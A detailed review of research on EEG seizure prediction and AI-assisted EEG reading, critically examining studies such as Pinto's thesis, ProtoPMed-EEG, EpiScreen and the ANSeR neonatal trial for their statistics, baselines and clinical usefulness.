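Pinto and colleagues tested the muscle hypothesis by retraining the model on one kind of feature at a time: power in a single frequency band, total power, or the variance of the signal. Muscle artefacts typically appear in the beta and gamma bands, so a model trained on slower waves should do much worse if muscle was the explanation. For the first test seizure, all the versions separated preictal from other EEG about equally well. For the second, most of the curves had a similar shape, but the delta, theta and total-power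 versions would have raised more false alarms, and the alpha and gamma versions would have raised none. They rejected the hypothesis and concluded that the whole background of the EEG had probably changed before the seizures.

The test is clever but does not justify that much confidence. A jerk also moves the electrodes and their wires, which adds slow waves to the trace and raises both total power and variance. Movement could therefore explain a change in every band, and so could sleep. Pinto asks in the thesis whether the gamma features were tracking sleep and waking, since the waking EEG contains more muscle activity. Falling asleep also alters the slower bands. The other models help little, because the neural networks predicted one of the same two seizures and the SVMs predicted neither.

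Batista (2022), in *On the clinical acceptance of EEG seizure prediction methodologies*, repeated the single-band retraining on patient 8902 and three others with a new set of SVMs. In some cases, using different features completely changed the model's behaviour, so the broad agreement between bands does not always hold. Across 40 patients, Batista's models had a mean sensitivity of 0.34 and did better than chance in 40% of them, but raised 1.78 false alarms an hour.

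Pinto and colleagues could have tested for muscle activity more directly by asking a clinician to look at the EEG wherever gamma power was high. They considered this but decided it would be too much work. However, a random sample of 100 five-second windows is less than nine minutes of EEG. Clinicians may be unable to recognise a preictal state, but they routinely recognise muscle activity, so their review would have answered the question they had raised.

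### An earlier study of clinical acceptance

Before the interviews, Pinto's group had studied the obstacles to using seizure predictors in the clinic, working only from published literature. They started with six works: three reviews of seizure prediction, a survey of devices, an article on patients' views and a book on interpretable machine learning. From these they drew a network of 20 "actors", including patients, ethics committees, regulations, performance and trust, and traced how each affects the others.

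The result was four recommendations: researchers should state what they assume about the brain, say which device they have in mind, compare their method with one that has already reached patients, and put effort into explaining their models. The choice of device affects how much warning is needed. A study that allows ten seconds between alarm and seizure may report good figures, but that is too short for rescue medication, which takes minutes to work.

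The group mainly concluded that clinicians need explanations of a model's decisions, but not a model simple enough to follow throughout. As evidence, Pinto cites the NeuroVista Seizure Advisory System, an implant that Cook and colleagues tested in a human trial published in 2013. Its algorithm took 16 inputs, selected from 288 combinations of channel, filter and measurement, and passed them through ten layers. Nobody could follow the whole calculation, but Pinto argues that it was still explainable because its inputs were familiar EEG measurements and its output was a level of risk.

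The trial arguably supports a different conclusion. Familiar inputs may have helped to persuade an ethics committee, but Cook's team first ran the algorithm on recordings from each patient and gave its warnings only to patients in whom it had performed satisfactorily.

Pinto acknowledges that the acceptance study neglected patients, and planned to interview them along with clinicians, data scientists and lawyers. The 2023 interviews covered only clinicians and data scientists. Newer work on explanations has not necessarily filled the gap. In *Opening the Black Box*, Hasija, Kuschel and colleagues (2025) use SHAP to explain predictions from a wearable sensor. They hope the explanations will make patients more willing to use such devices, but do not report testing them with patients or clinicians.

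### Testing against chance and against the clock

If nobody can check an alarm by looking at the EEG, researchers can check the predictor's record instead. The simplest test is whether its alarms did better than chance. In a surrogate test, researchers keep the alarms where they are, move the seizures to random times in the recording, and count how many the alarms would still have "predicted". They repeat this many times and compare the real count with the random ones.

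Suppose warnings cover 20% of a recording. A seizure at a random time has a 20% chance of falling under a warning, so a single success means little. The probability of catching two out of two by chance is 4%. With five seizures, the probability of catching three or more by chance is about 6%, so a predictor must catch at least four to do better than chance at the usual 5% level. Most of the 40 patients in the interview study had only one to three test seizures. The SVMs counted as better than chance in patient 53402 based on a single test seizure.

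The evolutionary-algorithm study was larger, with 238 test seizures in 93 patients. Pinto and colleagues' method did better than chance in 32% of patients, and a conventional method they used for comparison did so in 35%, both far above the 5% expected from luck. But the two methods succeeded in largely different patients. Only the new method succeeded in 21 patients, only the conventional one in 24, and both in nine. If success with one method were unrelated to success with the other, both would have succeeded in about 11.

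The team takes this as a sign that different patients need different methods. The same result could also occur if many of the passes were accidental or the test was too lenient. A preictal change strong enough to be useful should presumably show up with more than one reasonable method, at least in some patients, and there is no hint of that in the overlap.

A surrogate test also cannot show whether a predictor has learned anything beyond the time of day. Pinto cites studies of long-term EEG in which 86% to 92% of patients had seizures that followed a daily cycle. In such a patient, a model that only recognised sleep could predict the real seizures better than randomly placed ones. Hasija and colleagues' predictor used heart rate, skin conductance, temperature and the time of day, and their SHAP values showed that time of day contributed most in one of the two test rounds they present. This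 explanation was useful, and understanding it did not require recognising a preictal state.

The clinicians in the 2023 interviews raised the same concern, asking whether the models did well only in patients whose seizures tended to come at similar hours. In response, Pinto and colleagues compared the logistic regression with a simple clock that warned every day from 30 minutes before to 30 minutes after the times of the three training seizures. They treated the EEG model as a forecast, with a warning active whenever Firing Power was above the threshold. They report that the EEG model caught 29% of seizures on average with 1 hour 32 minutes of warning, while the clock caught 15% with 2 hours 52 minutes.

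Time in warning matters because a device that warns all day catches every seizure. The reported figure for the EEG model does not match the thesis, where the warning times for the 40 patients average about 4 hours 50 minutes. One patient's total is over 24 hours, so the EEG model's times can hardly be hours per day, as the clock's evidently are. The claim that the EEG model spent less time in warning is therefore unreliable.

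The patient-by-patient results are also less favorable to the EEG model. It caught a larger share of seizures than the clock in 17 patients, but its listed warning time was also longer in 11 of them, so it beat the clock on both measures in six. The clock was also a weak baseline. Its warnings covered about 12% of each day, so random warnings of the same length would have caught about 12% of seizures, and the clock caught 15%. A better baseline would learn a patient's daily cycle from months of seizures. Pinto describes a 2017 study by Karoly and colleagues that came closer to this by comparing an EEG model, a daily cycle and a combination of the two. The combination performed best, which suggests that EEG can add information to the clock in patients with long recordings.

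### Prospective studies

All the tests so far replayed old recordings. Researchers can imitate real use by training on earlier seizures and testing on later ones, but they still know the results when they choose which method to publish. Patients in hospital also sleep badly and take less medication than usual, so their seizures may not resemble those at home. In *Multiscale predictive modeling robustly improves the accuracy of pseudo-prospective seizure forecasting*, Acharya, Conrad and colleagues (2025) find that existing algorithms reach only moderate accuracy even on selected, pre-cut pieces of EEG. They write that on continuous recordings the algorithms either miss many seizures or spend too much time in a warning state.

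NeuroVista remains the reference point for prospective work because its implant recorded continuously from people in daily life. DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan (2019), who helped develop it, state in *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* that no earlier group had shown its predictions to be better than chance. *Seizure Forecasting*, a 2021 paper on the views of patients and caregivers, reports that the trial showed that forecasts tailored to one person are viable. Competitions on the NeuroVista recordings later produced better algorithms, and adding sleep, weather and the time of day also improved the forecasts. The same paper notes that researchers have forecast seizures better than chance from patients' diaries alone. A predictor that uses implanted EEG has to do better than diaries to justify the operation.

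Diaries are an unreliable standard, however. The NeuroVista recordings differed considerably from patients' diaries, and a correct warning counts as a false alarm if nobody records the seizure. An Australian trial registered in 2025 with the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry (ANZCTR) uses an EEG system called Minder to measure how accurate diaries are and tracks whether the recordings change treatment, but it does not test forecasts. The problem is more pressing for a trial listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, in which people wear consumer EEG headbands at home every day for at least 12 weeks. That trial tests a prediction algorithm prospectively, a real advance on replayed recordings, but participants report their own seizures through an app, supplemented by medical records when available.

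Episeras, also called mjn-SERAS, is already on the market in Europe. It records EEG from the ear and sounds an alarm when it detects an approaching seizure. According to pharmaphorum's *Wearable alert system for epileptics set for European launch*, it is certified as a medical device in the EU and Britain, and the companies behind it are running a trial in Spain, Britain and Germany. *Validation of the mjn-SERAS medical device for the early detection* (Torres-Gaona, Gómez and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for the trial, a randomised study of how accurately the device predicts seizures in everyday life and how it affects users psychologically and socially. The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of the Epilepsy-related Quality of Life, Seizure-related Accidents*, lists a target of 130 participants.

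Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Intelligentes Mini-EEG kann vor epileptischen Anfällen warnen* (November 2026) reported that a mini-EEG device can recognise a large share of seizures in advance and considerably reduce seizure-related accidents. This is the most encouraging result so far for prediction from outside the skull, and accidents are a better measure than sensitivity because they matter directly to patients. However, the result comes from an interim analysis on a conference poster, and the share of seizures caught is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms and the time spent in warning.

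In *Seizure forecasting by tracking cortical response to electrical stimulation*, Laiou and colleagues recorded from inside the skull and found that the EEG some time after an electrical pulse may be more informative about coming seizures than the EEG during passive monitoring. If that holds up, part of the preictal state would be visible only in the brain's response to stimulation, and even a skilled clinician could not see it in the resting trace.

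### Whether a good record can replace looking

A predictor's past performance can justify switching it on, as it did for NeuroVista, but it cannot show whether a particular alarm is correct. Pinto cites targets of 90% sensitivity and 0.15 false alarms an hour. For a patient who has one seizure a week, a device that just met both targets would give an average of 0.9 correct alarms and about 25 false ones a week, so one alarm in 29 would be correct. For a patient who has a seizure every day, one in five would be correct.

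Whether that is good enough depends on what the patient does with the warning. Climbing down from a ladder is a minor inconvenience, but taking rescue medication 26 times a week would be dangerous, and living with that many warnings could cause considerable anxiety. This is one reason for the move towards probabilistic forecasts, which make it easier to respond in proportion to the risk. *ECG-based epileptic seizure prediction*, a study of heart rate, likewise finds yes-or-no prediction inadequate and considers probabilities more promising. However, a forecast has to be calibrated, and calibrating it for one person requires data from many seizures.

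Pinto compares opaque predictors with antidepressants, which doctors prescribe because they work even though nobody fully understands how. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a drug trial tests the same molecule in everyone, while most of these predictors are fitted to one patient, and retraining produces a new model with no track record. A randomised trial can partly address this by testing the whole procedure, including the fitting, and measuring whether people who use the device have fewer accidents. Such a trial doesn't require anyone to verify individual alarms. A positive result would support using the device in similar patients, but each new user would still need a trial period to find out whether it works for them.

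Clinicians could contribute more to that trial period than to reviewing alarms. They can check that the signal is clean and notice when a change of drug has made the old record unreliable. Clinicians in the 2023 interviews also wanted to know what the models would do when a patient ate, got up or scratched their head. A technologist could test this in an afternoon with the patient's own device, without having to recognise a preictal state. If the predicted risk rose every time the patient chewed, the technologist would have found a fault that might take months to show up in the seizure record.

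## Reading experiments: EEG interpretation with and without assistance

In a reading experiment, clinicians label EEG recordings with and without a tool's help, and researchers count the mistakes, whereas interviews record what clinicians think of the tool. Counting mistakes requires a correct label for each recording, so these experiments cover seizures, periodic patterns and discharges already in the EEG, not predictions of future seizures.

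### ProtoPMed-EEG: eight readers and 100 samples

Barnett and colleagues tested ProtoPMed-EEG, their model that compares a new EEG with stored examples, with the kind of people who might use it when no specialist is available. They invited 13 people. Eight completed both stages of the experiment, and two completed only the first. The eight included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from fields such as neurology, stroke medicine and dermatology. None was an EEG expert, and all received basic training material on the patterns.

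Each reader sorted the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart and in a different order, choosing among the model's six classes or answering "no idea". In one stage they saw only the EEG, and in the other they also saw the model's probability for each class and one stored example that the model scored as similar. Barnett and colleagues randomly assigned readers to get this help in the first or second stage, and gave nobody feedback. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it.

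| Reader | Stage with AI | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second | 41% | 80% | 39 |
| 2 | Second | 40% | 64% | 24 |
| 3 | Second | 47% | 65% | 18 |
| 5 | Second | 48% | 75% | 27 |
| 8 | Second | 52% | 79% | 27 |
| 4 | First | 48% | 82% | 34 |
| 6 | First | 44% | 59% | 15 |
| 7 | First | 56% | 67% | 11 |

Practice explains little of this. Readers who had the AI second gained an average of 27 points with it, and those who had it first gained 20. If practice adds the same amount to whichever stage comes second, it added three or four points and the AI added about 23. The result for reader 7 is weak because it was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.043). But if the AI made no difference, all eight readers would improve by chance in only about one of 256 experiments.

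The readers did not obviously learn to read EEG from the model. Working without AI, the three readers who had already used it scored 49%, and the five who had not scored 46%. All seven readers who answered a survey felt that they had improved after the stage with AI, while only three felt so after the stage without it. Groups this small could hide a real benefit, but the readers were more confident that they had improved than these scores justify.

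The journal version, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024), gives average error rates for each pattern. Without AI, readers recognised 45% of seizures and classed 25% as "other", a category that includes normal EEG. With AI, they recognised 65% and classed 13% as "other". They also mistook fewer harmless or ambiguous samples for seizures. The largest drop was in generalised periodic discharges, which they called seizures 22% of the time without AI and 10% with it.

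These figures give some support to intensive-care staff using the model to decide when to call a neurologist. A nurse who mislabels a seizure as periodic discharges would probably still call, so the 13% may matter more than the 35% that readers mislabelled in total. The labels are less reliable as a basis for treatment. Readers with AI wrongly reported a seizure in about 3% of non-seizure samples, averaged over the five other classes. If seizures made up 2% of what they read, rather than the sixth in the experiment, only about 29% of their seizure labels would be correct, compared with about 11% without AI.

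### Clear samples and unknown errors

Barnett and colleagues chose samples on which the experts who had labelled them largely agreed. This made the correct answers trustworthy but removed the borderline patterns for which doctors most need help. It probably also inflated the model's performance, because samples that divide experts tend to be hard for software trained on their votes. The readers' 71% cannot be compared with the 65% rate at which individual experts matched the consensus on the full collection, because that collection included harder samples.

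A test of oversight also has to show what readers do when the model is wrong. The appendix to the study gives each reader's errors by pattern but does not separate the samples that the model labelled correctly from those it got wrong. Nor does it give the model's own accuracy on the 100 samples. Without these figures, the 71% could describe two very different groups of readers. Suppose the model was right on 80 samples:

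- Readers who were correct on 85% of those 80, and on 15% of the 20 that the model got wrong, would score 68 + 3 = 71.
- Readers who were correct on 75% of the 80, and on 55% of the other 20, would score 60 + 11 = 71.

The first group mostly accepts the model's wrong advice. The second rejects more than half of it, but also rejects more good advice. Only the second group provides much of a safeguard, and the published results are consistent with either. Researchers in other branches of medicine have addressed this uncertainty by deliberately giving readers wrong advice.

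Two readers chose the same label 47% of the time without AI (kappa 0.35) and 62% of the time with it (kappa 0.54). Agreement would rise if the AI helped readers see the correct pattern, but also if they copied the same model's answers, so the increase alone doesn't show which happened.

It is also unclear whether the explanation helped, because no group saw the probabilities without a stored example. Barnett and colleagues argue that the examples let users judge how far to trust a prediction, but the bar chart of probabilities alone may have produced the whole gain. The readers' comments slightly support this second possibility. One found it "useful to have the probabilities", while another thought that the AI struggled most with finding a comparable EEG.

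Readers took an average of 32 seconds to decide with AI and 25 without, which might mean that they were weighing the example against the trace. The preprint gives the spread of these times as ±3 and ±39 seconds, while the journal prints what appear to be the same numbers as ranges, 32–33 and 25–39 seconds. With a spread of 39 seconds in one condition, a seven-second difference is weak evidence that the AI slowed readers down. Even if it did, it would add less than 12 minutes per 100 samples.

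*Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* (Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues, 2026), a review of research up to July 2026, lists human-factors testing and prospective evaluation of workflow among the prerequisites for safe clinical use. The ProtoPMed-EEG experiment is a good start on human-factors testing, but it tested a model from 2022. A more accurate model could change the result in either direction, because readers would get better advice but would have fewer errors to practise on and more reason to stop checking the raw EEG.

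### Quantitative EEG with and without the raw trace

The compressed displays called quantitative EEG are an older form of help. *Sensitivity of quantitative EEG for seizure identification in the intensive care unit* (Haider, Esteller and colleagues, 2016) compared reading the display alone with reading it beside the raw trace. The study used six hours of EEG from each of 15 patients, recorded between 2008 and 2010. Nine specialists read the raw EEG to establish where the seizures were. Three read each recording, and at least two had to agree on a seizure for it to count. Nine others, all experienced with quantitative EEG, marked probable seizures, each seeing a given recording in only one of the two formats.

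| Format | Seizures found | False detections per hour | Median time for six hours of EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display alone | 67% | 1.0 | 6 minutes |
| Display and raw trace | 68% | 0.5 | 14.5 minutes |
| Raw trace alone | Used as the standard | Used as the standard | 19 minutes |
| Detection software | 27% | 0.07 | Not applicable |

Access to the raw trace halved the false detections but hardly changed the share of seizures found. This would be expected if readers opened the trace mainly where the display looked suspicious, as Haider and colleagues encouraged them to do. They could then reject artefacts, but they would have no reason to look for a seizure that left no mark on the display. When a detection had to fall within one minute of the true onset instead of two and a half, the share of seizures found dropped to 51% with the display alone and 63% with the display and raw trace together,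 so the raw trace also helped readers time seizures.

The averages do not show how much results varied between patients. In one recording with 12 faint, slow seizures, readers found 31% from the display alone and 69% when they also had the trace. In another, with 23 brief seizures among frequent periodic discharges, the trace seemed to do harm, as readers found 97% without it and 52% with it. Of the three readers who had the trace for that recording, one found none of the seizures, one found about 61% and one found about 96%.

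Haider and colleagues suggest that readers changed their minds about the seizures after seeing the periodic discharges in the raw EEG. This is plausible, since one of the three specialists who set the standard had also labelled all of this patient's seizures as periodic discharges. But different people read the two formats, so one strict reader may account for the gap. Either way, reading the raw EEG exposed a disagreement about what counts as a seizure that was not visible on the colour display.

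The averages also give a patient with one seizure the same weight as a patient with 49. With every seizure weighted equally, experts found about 82% of seizures using the display alone and about 76% using the display and the raw trace together. Neither way of counting shows that the raw trace helps experts find more seizures.

The time saved is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The specialists who read only the raw EEG also had to mark the end of each seizure, how far it spread and any periodic or rhythmic patterns, while the others marked only when seizures began. Other studies found larger savings. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a study of 118 adults in which spectrogram-guided review of 24 hours of EEG took an average of 8 minutes, compared with 38 for full visual review, and detected 87% of seizures. At that rate, a unit with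 twenty monitored patients could finish its daily reading in under three hours but would miss about one seizure in eight.

The software's 27% comes from a version of Persyst that is long out of date, so it is weak evidence about current detectors. The comparison between the two formats read by humans is more relevant today, because spectrograms still discard the shape of the waves. Sun, Ma and Lv, in *Detection of seizure patterns with multichannel amplitude-integrated EEG*, likewise found such displays sensitive and quick for screening but concluded that they could not replace careful review of the continuous EEG.

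A raw trace is also a weaker check when it comes from few electrodes. In *Wearable Reduced-Channel EEG System for Remote Seizure Monitoring*, specialists working without software found 61% of seizures by consensus in recordings from four small sensors. They were cautious, with 80% of their marks correct and only one false mark in about 500 hours. The study compares the 61% with a consensus sensitivity of 75% for conventional EEG in intensive care. The specialists had no earlier experience with the sparse format, so training might narrow the gap.

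### Nurses at the bedside

Nurses are already at the bedside, so they can look at a display far more often than a neurologist can read the EEG. Bitar and colleagues describe a study in which 65 intensive-care nurses, after brief training in quantitative EEG, identified seizures with 74% sensitivity and 92% specificity, 132 minutes sooner than the usual neurophysiology service. For nonconvulsive seizures, detecting them two hours sooner could matter more than a moderate loss of accuracy.

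*4209 Early Electrographic Seizure Detection by Neuro ICU Nurses* (Kaleem, Kang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to test this in a working unit. After a standard training session, nurses at Duke University Hospital read the bedside display every hour, while the usual EEG review and treatment continue unchanged. Two neurophysiologists who don't know the nurses' answers later score the raw EEG. The design measures how well nurses read the display under real conditions without putting patients at risk, but it cannot show whether acting on their readings would help.

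If the 92% specificity applied to each hourly reading, a patient with no seizures would have about two false reports a day, and a unit with twenty such patients would have nearly 40. Someone who can read the raw EEG would have to check these reports. Nurses with a display can therefore help a neurologist check the EEG sooner, but the neurologist's check is still necessary.

Training and experience make a large difference. Haider and colleagues cite an earlier study of a display that plots EEG amplitude over time, on which experienced readers reached 87% and inexperienced readers 52%. The type of display also matters. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* summarises results from a collection of 562 seizures. A display of differences between the two sides of the brain picked up 94% of focal seizures, while a frequency spectrogram did best on seizures that began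 in one place and then spread widely, at 84%. A nurse given only one display will tend to miss the seizures it shows poorly.

### Experts who confirm a detector's spikes

Software can help experts find the brief discharges between seizures, often called spikes, which are tedious to search for by hand. Lodder and van Putten (2014), in *A Self-Adapting System for the Automated Detection of Inter-Ictal Epileptiform Discharges*, designed a detector that compares the EEG with a large database of example waveforms and gives each candidate a certainty value. The reviewer sees the ten candidates with the highest values. Lodder and van Putten wanted the search to be faster than a manual one and just as reliable.

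Experts seem to accept most of what automated spike detectors find. *Spatiotemporal Mapping of Interictal Spike Propagation* used a detector on intracranial recordings and reports that human reviewers confirmed, on average, more than 75% of its detections in an earlier validation. This figure reflects false alarms but not missed spikes. Reviewers may also accept a doubtful waveform more readily because the software has already marked it.

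How much missed spikes matter depends on what the doctor needs them for. *Feasibility of high‐density electric source imaging in the presurgical workflow* examined a technique that uses many scalp electrodes to calculate where in the brain a patient's spikes arise. Persyst's detector found 77% of the spikes that people had marked by eye, with wide variation between patients. The calculated locations were about as far from the tissue that surgeons later removed whether people searched for spikes by eye alone or with the software, and the software shortened the review. The calculation needs only 30 to 40 spikes of each type, so a detector can miss a quarter of a patient's spikes without harm if there are hundreds. The same detector could mislead the doctor when a diagnosis depends on two spikes in an hour.

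That study has an advantage over most research on spikes, because the site of surgery does not depend on anyone's reading. The same paper cites work in which three skilled readers, compared in pairs, found on average only about 45% of one another's spikes. Two experts checking the same detector's list might therefore return noticeably different lists. Tang and colleagues' ranking test of ProtoEEG-kNN does not fill this gap, because ranking examples is a different task from reading EEG with and without them.

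### EpiScreen: neurologists and clinical notes

Clinical history is another kind of assistance, and it can distort a reading experiment if only some readers have it. In the first phase of *Diagnostic Value of Electroencephalography with Ten Electrodes in Critically Ill Patients*, the neurologists who read the full EEG also had a spectrogram, video and the patient's clinical information. Those who read the ten-electrode EEG had none of these, so any difference between the groups could come from the missing electrodes or the missing context.

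In *EpiScreen*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on hospital notes alone to distinguish epilepsy from psychogenic non-epileptic seizures, which resemble epileptic seizures but have psychological causes. The model does not analyse EEG waveforms, though the notes often describe an EEG in words. Two neurology residents and two senior neurologists, each pair deciding by consensus, diagnosed 300 cases from a Boston hospital with and without the model. The model gave them a predicted diagnosis and a score for how strongly each sentence in the notes had influenced that prediction.

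The residents' accuracy rose from 79.3% to 88.0% and the senior neurologists' from 81.7% to 89.3%. The model alone scored 81.0%. The largest gain was 8.7 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues describe it as an absolute 10.9%, but that is the relative increase.

The unaided scores are less impressive than they look because about 77% of the cases were epilepsy, so a doctor who diagnosed everyone with it would have been right that often. The senior neurologists wrongly diagnosed epilepsy in 37 of roughly 70 patients with psychogenic seizures when working alone, and in 19 with the model. The residents instead tended to miss epilepsy, in 36 patients on their own and in 14 with the model. Both improvements matter because a wrong diagnosis of epilepsy can lead to years of unnecessary drugs, and a missed one can leave the condition untreated.

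Unlike the ProtoPMed-EEG experiment, this one shows that clinicians rejected some wrong advice. The model made 57 errors and the residents who used it made 36, so the residents must have been right in at least 21 of the cases the model got wrong. The senior neurologists must have been right in at least 25. Neurologists know how to weigh a witness's description of an attack, so the clinicians checking this model could compare its prediction with evidence of their own.

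The size of the benefit is uncertain, however. Zhou and colleagues do not describe the order of the two readings or any interval between them, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same case twice. Only two pairs of clinicians took part. The team used the hospital's main discharge diagnosis as the correct answer and excluded patients with both conditions, who are among the hardest to diagnose. As with ProtoPMed-EEG, nobody saw the prediction without its explanation. In one example, the highest-scoring sentence described left arm movements and left eye fluttering, which a neurologist would recognise as relevant. The top ten also included a remark that the patient spoke fluently, which is much harder to connect with either diagnosis.

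Earlier work suggests a limit to what a patient's history can provide. *Large language models for neurology* summarises a test on 41 patients' descriptions of their own attacks. Three experienced neurologists averaged 71% accuracy, with both diagnoses weighted equally, and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, reached at most 64%. Scored the same way, clinicians in the EpiScreen study reached roughly 70–74% unaided and 81–84% aided. A doctor with the notes can therefore make a better guess about whether a patient has epilepsy, but needs the EEG to tell whether an alarm during the night was a seizure.

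## Trials and observation of EEG algorithms in use

Hospital staff have to notice an alarm during their other work, decide whether to look at the EEG, and act in time, whereas participants in a reading experiment have the recording open and no other tasks. A study of an algorithm in use measures the combined effect of the software and these steps, so a disappointing result may come from the software, the staff or the way the unit combines them.

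### The ANSeR trial

Most seizures in newborns show only on the EEG, and many of their unusual movements are not seizures. Pavel, Rennie and colleagues (2020), in *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition*, tested whether the ANSeR detector helps staff recognise seizures. Between February 2015 and February 2017, eight neonatal units in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK randomly assigned 264 infants to EEG monitoring with or without ANSeR. All were born near term or had reached that age, and either had suspected seizures or were at high risk of them. The analysis covers 258 infants, 128 with ANSeR and 130 without.

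Both groups had a nine-electrode EEG on a screen beside the cot, along with a compressed display of its amplitude, so the trial tested only what the algorithm adds to EEG. For the ANSeR group, a laptop also plotted the probability of a seizure. When the probability passed 0.5, an alarm sounded and a red marker appeared on the compressed display.

In an earlier test, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 had raised the share of seizures detected from 53% to 75%, but it had also raised false alarms from 0.04 to 0.36 an hour, or from about one a day to nearly nine. Pavel and colleagues chose 0.5 because they expected staff to lose confidence in a detector with more false alarms and silence it.

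Every hour, staff noted on a form whether they had recognised a seizure. A seizure hour also counted as recognised if they gave an antiseizure drug during that hour or the next. Two experts who did not know each infant's group later marked the seizures in the full recording, and a seizure counted only if their marks overlapped for at least 30 seconds.

| Outcome | With ANSeR | Without ANSeR |
|---|---|---|
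| Infants with seizures whom staff identified | 26 of 32 (81.3%) | 34 of 38 (89.5%) |
| Infants without seizures whom staff wrongly identified | 15 of 96 (15.6%) | 10 of 92 (10.9%) |
| Seizure hours that staff identified | 177 of 268 (66.0%) | 177 of 391 (45.3%) |
| Hours marked on the form without a confirmed seizure | 97 of 247 (39.3%) | 80 of 214 (37.4%) |
| Infants with seizures who received an inappropriate drug dose | 12 of 32 (37.5%) | 12 of 38 (31.6%) |
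| Infants without seizures who received an inappropriate drug dose | 10 of 96 (10.4%) | 4 of 92 (4.3%) |

Only the difference in seizure hours was statistically significant. It was 20.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 37.1), below the team's target of 25 points.

### More seizure hours, but no more infants

The two main results differ partly because staff had to recognise a seizure in only one hour, or give one therapeutic dose, to identify an infant. Infants with seizures had them in eight to ten hours on average, which gave staff many chances. Suppose staff recognise each seizure hour independently, 45% of the time without the algorithm and 66% with it. For an infant with five seizure hours, they would recognise at least one 95% of the time without the algorithm and 99.5% of the time with it. Real hours are not independent, but the example shows how an algorithm can greatly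 increase the share of seizure hours recognised while barely changing the share of infants identified.

The algorithm could have made more difference for infants with few seizures, but these cases are hard for everyone. All six infants whom staff missed in the ANSeR group had 40 minutes of seizures or less in the whole recording. ANSeR raised no alarm for two of them, whose seizures were faint and confined to a small area. It evidently raised an alarm for the other four, but staff neither recorded a seizure nor gave a drug. Pavel and colleagues think these seizures were too short. Staff may have looked at the trace and rejected a correct alarm, or they may not have looked at all. The trial's outcomes do not show which happened, and the difference matters to anyone relying on clinicians to check alarms.

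Because the trial was open, some of the gain in hours may reflect better record-keeping. Staff knew which infants had the algorithm, and they filled in the form on which the result depended. A nurse who already knows that an infant is having seizures has little reason to note them again every hour, but an alarm is a reminder to do so. Giving credit for drug doses only partly corrects for this, because staff don't give a new dose for every seizure. The experts' masked reading protects the list of true seizure hours from this bias, but not the list of hours that staff recognised.

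The unequal number of seizure hours makes the result harder to interpret. Staff identified 177 hours in each group, but the percentages differ because the group without ANSeR had 391 seizure hours and the group with it had 268. An infant with very long seizures can strongly affect a group's percentage. For example, if one infant without ANSeR had 40 seizure hours and staff identified five of them, excluding that infant would raise the group's figure from 45% to 49%. The team calculated the confidence interval by resampling whole infants, which accounts for this effect and is one reason the interval is so wide.

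The trial does not establish that ANSeR prevented seizure activity by prompting earlier treatment. The median total of seizure activity was lower with ANSeR, at 32 minutes against 47, but the interval for the difference runs from 38 minutes less to 16 minutes more. The trial also gave no instructions on treatment, so recognising a seizure sooner did not necessarily lead to giving a drug sooner.

Pavel and colleagues conclude that ANSeR is safe and did not lead to unnecessary medication. That seems too strong for the infants without seizures, the group in which a false alarm can do most harm. Ten of them with ANSeR and four without received an inappropriate dose, defined as one given when experts had confirmed no seizure in that hour or the one before. The interval for the difference, from 0.3 points lower to 13.5 points higher with ANSeR, only just includes zero, so the algorithm may have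 caused extra treatment, though the trial didn't establish that it did.

### The weekend result

After seeing the data, Pavel and colleagues compared seizure hours at weekends and on weekdays. At weekends, staff identified 73.2% of seizure hours with ANSeR and 36.7% without it. On weekdays, the figures were 63.5% and 46.8%. The gap was more than twice as large at weekends, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). The team suggests that fewer EEG experts were available at weekends, and that units without such experts might benefit more from the algorithm.

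That is plausible, but other results fit it poorly. Hospitals also have fewer staff at night, but the gap was no larger at night than during the day. A shortage of experts would explain why unaided recognition fell by ten points at weekends, but not why recognition with ANSeR rose by ten. The weekend figures come from only 23 infants with seizures. A trial in units with little EEG experience would test the idea properly, since staff in all eight units in this trial knew how to monitor newborns with EEG and had been trained to read it.

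### Headbands in ambulances and emergency departments

Emergency departments often have no EEG for the first few hours, so a portable device gives staff both a recording and software that interprets it. Observational studies mostly measure the combined effect.

*From prehospital care to the emergency department* cites a meta-analysis in which rapid EEG devices were usually running within about an hour of the patient's arrival, while the first EEG in conventional care came after a median of 242 minutes. The review attributes the difference mainly to the equipment, because a nurse can fit a headband without waiting for a technologist. In the PHIRE study, described in *Point-of-Care EEG for Non-Convulsive Seizure and Status Epilepticus*, ambulance crews fitted Ceribell's headband in an average of two and a half minutes, and 94% of the recordings were interpretable. But only 76% had at least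 five minutes free of artefact. Clarity's seizure burden covers a five-minute window, so about a quarter of the recordings never contained enough clean EEG to fill it.

A 2023 study by Kozak, summarised in *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care*, describes ordinary use at a community hospital. Emergency doctors and nurses recorded EEG from 157 adults with the same headband, starting a median of 1.2 hours after arrival. Intensive-care doctors and neurologists reviewed the recordings, and about half of the patients later had a conventional EEG. Seizures or status epilepticus appeared in 14% of patients, other highly epileptiform patterns in 22%, slowing in 44% and normal activity in 20%. More than half of the recordings took place outside working hours, when a hospital of this kind is least likely to have an EEG reader on site. The 1.2 hours does not include the wait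 for someone to review the recording, which matters for patients whose treatment depends on an expert's opinion.

The number of false alerts depends heavily on the threshold. *From prehospital care to the emergency department* cites an evaluation of 353 recordings in which Clarity, set to alert at a seizure burden of 10%, had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 60% for status epilepticus. Kozak's 157 patients give a rough idea of what this would mean for one hospital. About ten of them had status epilepticus, so the software would flag nine of those, along with 59 of the other 147. Some of the 59 would deserve attention anyway, because about 47 of the 147 had shorter seizures or highly epileptiform patterns. But even if the software flagged all 47, the other 12 alerts would be for patients with nothing worse than slowing.

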